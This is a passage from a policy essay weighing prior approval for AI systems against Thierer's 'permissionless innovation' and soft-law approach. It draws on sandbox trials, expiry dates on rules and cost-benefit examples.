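A supervised trial keeps the number of users small. The EU's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test new systems under a regulator's guidance. Such trials reveal common problems but can miss rare ones. If 10,000 sessions pass without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a product with 100 million sessions a day would cause 30,000 serious incidents daily. The trial's users may also be more careful than the public, and they won't include criminals.

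An expiry date prevents an outdated restriction from lasting just because nobody gets round to repealing it. Parliament might have reviewed Britain's fourteen-day embryo limit sooner if the limit had needed renewal. But a useful rule can also lapse by accident. The American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023 because one senator's objection blocked quick Senate passage of an extension that the House had approved 409 to 1. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the basic powers permanent and putting expiry dates only on details such as compute thresholds.

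### The case against prior approval

Some critics think governments should drop prior approval for most AI rather than make approval faster. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new technology without asking first. Thierer mainly opposes a global AI regulator, bans and pauses, but also criticises rules that require prior approval, such as a proposal to treat AI systems as unlawful by default until their developers show they are safe.

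Thierer argues that such a rule does hidden harm, including lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs. It also prevents people from learning by trial and error, which Thierer thinks has already happened in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Instead of prior approval, Thierer favours "soft law", meaning informal rules and professional norms that can change as the technology does. Developers, professional bodies and governments would keep talking and deal with problems as they appeared. Like McGinnis, Thierer thinks rivalry between countries makes bans and pauses futile.

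This argument is strong against a rule that covers every AI product. Suppose a homework app is worth $100,000 a day and could do at most $10 million of harm. A thirty-day review would cost $3 million in lost value. If the review had a 50% chance of preventing the harm, it would be worth that cost only if the harm was more than 60% likely. AI also changes quickly, which is a reason to prefer guidance, because a professional body can rewrite it in weeks.

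The case for trial and error is much weaker for a model that can break into hardened networks. Trial and error works when people survive the error and can correct it, and a pandemic or a published cyberweapon may not allow that. Thierer accepts that precaution may be necessary for some seriously risky uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, so the disagreement is over which uses are risky enough to require it. Thierer's argument about rival countries is also weaker against a short review than against a ban, because a country that waits thirty days gives up far less than one that stops.

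Another weakness of soft law is that it restrains only companies willing to follow it. Competition gives even developers who agree with the guidance a reason to ignore it, as Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause training showed. A legal requirement would impose the same wait on every developer.
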